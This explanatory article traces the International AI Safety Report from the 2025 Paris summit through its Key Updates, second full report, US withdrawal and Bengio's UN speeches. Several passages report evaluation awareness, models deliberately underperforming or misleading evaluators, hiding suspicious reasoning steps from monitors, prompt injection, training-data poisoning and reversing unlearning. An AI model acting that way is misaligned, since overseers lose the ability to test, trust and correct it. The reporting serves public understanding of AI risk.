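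The summit's final statement paid little attention to the report's subject. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January, the day after the report came out, and observed that it "barely mentions AI risks". By 7 February, EU delegations had a text ready for adoption in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Governments therefore had little time to use the published report, though their nominees had commented on drafts. The version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website names science as one of three guiding principles, but presents the summit's actions as ways to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides.

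According to the Law Gazette, sixty national governments, including China's, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union. The UK and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The United States gave no official reason for not signing. Its vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted speculation that the Americans also disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He cited a report in the *Times* that the US had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the UN. He said several other countries from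 the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

Bengio wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted, that science shows AI poses major risks soon enough that world leaders must take them "much more seriously". He also wrote, "The summit missed this opportunity." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for more urgency. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and whom the Secretariat had thanked in the report, was more positive. She thought the right people were having the right conversations, even if the summit's official actions brought no tangible progress.

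Bengio's post was more definite about timing than the report he had chaired. The experts had agreed that some harms were already occurring and that evidence of biological and cyber risks was growing. But they had not agreed on whether the gravest dangers were years or decades away, so Bengio's timing for those dangers was his own view.

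## The Key Updates of 2025, the second full report and Bengio's verdict

Eight months after the Paris summit, Bengio's team began to publish more often. The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered AI capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, on safeguards, followed on 25 November. In the foreword to the first, Bengio explained that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes sometimes took only weeks.

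### Why once a year was too slow

Bengio made the argument at more length in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece for the newsletter Transformer published on the day of the first update. He wrote it with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the second full report. Their main example was reasoning models, which in January 2025 were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them daily and took them for granted. They warned that people who get used to each advance find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

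They backed this up with several measurements.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | Latest figure in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | about 75% | 85% |
| Reproducing real software flaws in one attempt | below 10% | almost 30% |
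| Length of software tasks done with 50% reliability | about 40 minutes | over two hours |

The exam scores are less exact than they look. The first reference in the Key Update is an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to its title, about 30% of the answers in the exam's chemistry and biology sections are probably wrong. On FrontierMath, the best models had reached the score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. The released version of o3 scored well below that.

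The task lengths are the time a person would need for the same work. The Key Update starts from 18 minutes instead of 40 because its comparison goes back a full year, but both sets of figures imply that the length doubled about every four and a half months. At that rate, it grows more than sixfold in a year, so on this measure Bengio was right that a yearly report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared. The measure covers software engineering and reasoning tasks, and the evidence for similar trends in other fields was only preliminary.

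AI did much worse at ordinary office work than at tests with clear answers. In a simulation of customer service, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks. The best model at open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, succeeded 12% of the time. Results for programmers varied. In large workplace experiments, programmers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but 16 experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer when they used AI tools. The opinion piece mentions the customer service result and calls the evidence on productivity mixed.

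Most of the gains had come without larger training runs. Developers had instead rewarded models for solving problems correctly and let them use more computing power on each answer. In the piece, Bengio and colleagues took this as a sign that more such techniques remained to be discovered, and that AI was more likely to keep improving than to level off. The Key Update makes no such forecast, and it includes evidence that supports sceptics. In one study, reasoning models failed at problems above a certain complexity even with enough computing power. In another, their scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions.

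### Biological weapons and evaluation awareness

Three AI companies had meanwhile faced the evidence dilemma. Anthropic could not determine whether Claude 4 Opus had dangerous enough knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to require its stricter protections, so it released the model with them. These protections include security against theft and restrictions on use. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that they would help a novice make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after judging the model's technical knowledge to be an early warning sign.

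Some evidence supported these decisions. In one study, language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But many of the relevant studies had not been peer-reviewed, and experts still disagreed about whether AI would help a realistic attacker much. The opinion piece is less cautious on this point than the Key Update. Bengio and his co-writers wrote that advanced models "could now assist in developing biological weapons", whereas the update says "could soon" and calls the evidence limited and contested.

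The companies were relying on tests, which could be misleading because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A model with this ability might hide a dangerous skill by doing badly on purpose, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. By October 2025 a few studies had shown models misleading their evaluators, mostly under laboratory conditions. Other research suggested that models were not yet good enough at this to cause harm in real use. The opinion piece therefore said only that evaluation awareness "may challenge" people's ability to oversee AI. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second full report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

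### The November update on safeguards

In his foreword to the second Key Update, Bengio called the year's work on managing risks "tangible progress". He added that significant gaps remained and that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Developers had become better at training models to resist attacks. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone gives a model an input designed to get around its safeguards. Developers reported falling success rates for these attacks, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. Some research found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts, regardless of the model's size.

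Open-weight models were by then less than a year behind the best closed ones, and their safeguards were still immature. Researchers had tried to protect them against harmful modification with techniques called "unlearning", but others reversed the effect by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data seemed to work better, though it is difficult to be sure of finding all of it in such large datasets.

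Developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading the intermediate steps it writes before it answers, which may reveal why it gave a harmful answer. But if they then train the model on what they find, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps while still giving the harmful answer. Many companies were layering their safeguards, but researchers had shown that an attack designed to break each layer in turn could still succeed.

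The number of companies with a Frontier AI Safety Framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. In its framework, each company explains how it will test its most capable models, which dangerous capabilities will trigger stricter protections, and what those protections will be. The first full report had described this kind of arrangement as one way to ease the evidence dilemma.

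More frameworks do not necessarily reduce risk. Many of their measures are voluntary, and one study found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They had done best on commitments such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models against theft. Many frameworks also don't connect a capability to the real-world harm it could do, and the companies have no clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Governments had begun to write their own rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the second version of China's AI safety framework, but most of these were too new for anyone to know whether they worked.

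### The second full report

The second full report came out on 3 February 2026. In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the team had used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts. He added that the report's scope was narrower so that it would complement other efforts, including the UN Scientific Panel.

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people used them. The systems' abilities were uneven. Some had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which are set for the world's best school students, yet leading systems still struggled to count the objects in a picture. AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes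 a year earlier. The opinion piece gave a much longer time, two hours, presumably because its figure required agents to succeed only half the time.

Evidence of harm outside the laboratory had also grown. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their tools in cyberattacks. The Office of the Chair noted in its press release that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and that underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to attackers with little skill. It also cited a study of 20 popular "nudify" apps, 19 of which specialised in simulating the undressing of women.

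According to the International AI Safety Report, AI progress could plausibly slow or stop by 2030 for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### "The ball is in policymakers' hands"

Bengio ended his foreword by writing that work with so many experts had left him "hopeful". He was blunter in an interview published the same day, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. A number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year", he said, but some of the most advanced models now showed early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. "We can't be in total denial about those risks," he said.

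Bengio somewhat exaggerated how new the evidence was. The interim report had already described AI systems that misled others without prompting, and the first full report covered a test in which o1 showed the basic capabilities for simple scheming. In 2025, researchers found such behaviour in more models.

Bengio also thought that efforts to reduce the risks were falling behind advances in AI. He cited a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He said AI had become useful to hackers far faster than anyone had learned to detect and block such use, so the ball was "in the hands of the policymakers". As chair he could say little more, because the report's rules did not let him tell governments what to do.

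At two points in the interview, Bengio spoke as a researcher and not as chair. First, he said that the growing evidence made him more optimistic about international cooperation. Every country wants the others to follow rules, he argued, and this had led to agreements on nuclear risks. His argument assumes that governments find the evidence convincing. Second, Transformer asked whether anyone would solve the alignment problem, making AI systems behave as people intend, before AI transforms society. "I really don't know," he said, and he was not confident enough to "retire and let others do it".

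Bengio also complained that the media and the public pay too little attention to power. Companies could use AI to create or protect monopolies, he said, and politicians could use it against their opponents.

Clare, one of the two lead writers, asked less of governments. According to China Daily, he said that a priority for policymakers, whatever their views on policy, was to better understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in".

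### New Delhi, Australia and the United States

The report was due to inform the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi later in February. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties from the summit, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. In a foreword to the report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote that safety for India and the Global South depends closely on inclusion and capable institutions, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. He also singled out "if-then" commitments, the idea behind the companies' frameworks, as a practical approach.

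Australia promoted the findings at home, as members are expected to do under the membership rules. Its government republished the first update on an official website, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), and named the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO. It later did the same for the second update, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), and for the second full report. This made the findings easier for Australian officials to find, but it does not show that anyone acted on them.

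The United States, by contrast, withdrew its support. Both Key Updates listed 30 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel, while the second full report lists 29, so the US probably dropped out between late November 2025 and early February 2026. Bengio said in a press interview at the time of publication that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version.

The reason is unclear. The Department of Commerce, which had an official on the panel for the first full report, did not respond to a request for comment. The US government may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been pulling out of international commitments in general, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

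The withdrawal had little effect on the report. Panel members have no vote on the text, American academics remained among the writers and senior advisers, and the leading American AI companies reviewed drafts. The withdrawal matters more after publication, because the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, no longer has even a loose commitment to promote the findings. Bengio said in the same interview that the greater the consensus around the world, the better.

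The publicity made it easy to miss that the US was no longer on the panel. In his foreword, Bengio referred to experts nominated by "over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations", which is accurate if the 29 countries are counted together with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The team already counted this way when the US was on the panel, as in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The report's entry on Bengio's website gives the figure as 29 nations.

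### The UN Scientific Panel

A few months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up the evidence dilemma. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, came out on 1 July 2026. The panel's summary says that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This omits the other half of the dilemma, the danger of acting too early, so it sounds more like an argument for early action.

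Bengio made a similar point in the panel's press release. He said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The UN report covers much more than the International AI Safety Report, including agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety. It also has a larger official audience. The panel's findings informed a July meeting in Geneva for which the UN convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). According to Mila, the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of the few countries that develop AI. In September the panel followed it with a brief that warned that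 people might not be able to keep more capable AI agents under control, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

### The speech to the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Bengio published his speech to the UN Security Council on his blog. He did not mention the International AI Safety Report, and he said much that the report's rules would have excluded. He called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced AI, a common definition of AI incidents, and a shared system for reporting them. He asked countries to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He also rejected AI companies' claim that competition gives them no choice, and said they can slow down.

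Several of these proposals address weaknesses that the second Key Update described. Companies set their own rules in largely voluntary frameworks, whereas a licence would bind them. Even leading companies often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents, and shared reporting could help correct this. But the updates didn't establish that licences or insurance would work, and the only evidence Bengio offered was the comparison with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

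His most demanding proposal was to require proof of safety before training as well as before release. The reports' findings suggest this would be hard. If models can recognise tests and behave well during them, good results prove little, and a developer cannot test a system that does not yet exist. A strict regulator might therefore have to refuse permission to train the most advanced models. Bengio would probably accept that, since he told the Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions to the risks. He did not discuss what would be lost by holding back useful AI, or the danger of choosing the wrong measures too early.

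Bengio was also more definite than he had been in February. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he granted that the future remained uncertain and debated. He also said he was confident that people could build AI that stays under their control. In the Transformer interview, he had not known whether anyone would manage this in time. The two statements are compatible, because people could be capable of building such AI and still do it too late.

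### Whether there will be a third edition

By early December 2026, neither Bengio nor the UK government appeared to have announced a third full report or named a chair for it. Mila's contract for the second report covered work only until the end of March 2026. Preparations for the second report had begun in February 2025, a year before it came out, so a third on the same schedule would already be well under way.

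There are some reasons to expect a third edition. The UK has agreed to provide staff until the participating countries find a permanent host, and Bengio's team designed the second full report to sit alongside the UN panel's work. If Bengio chaired a third edition, though, he would be responsible for two international assessments at once, because the UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.
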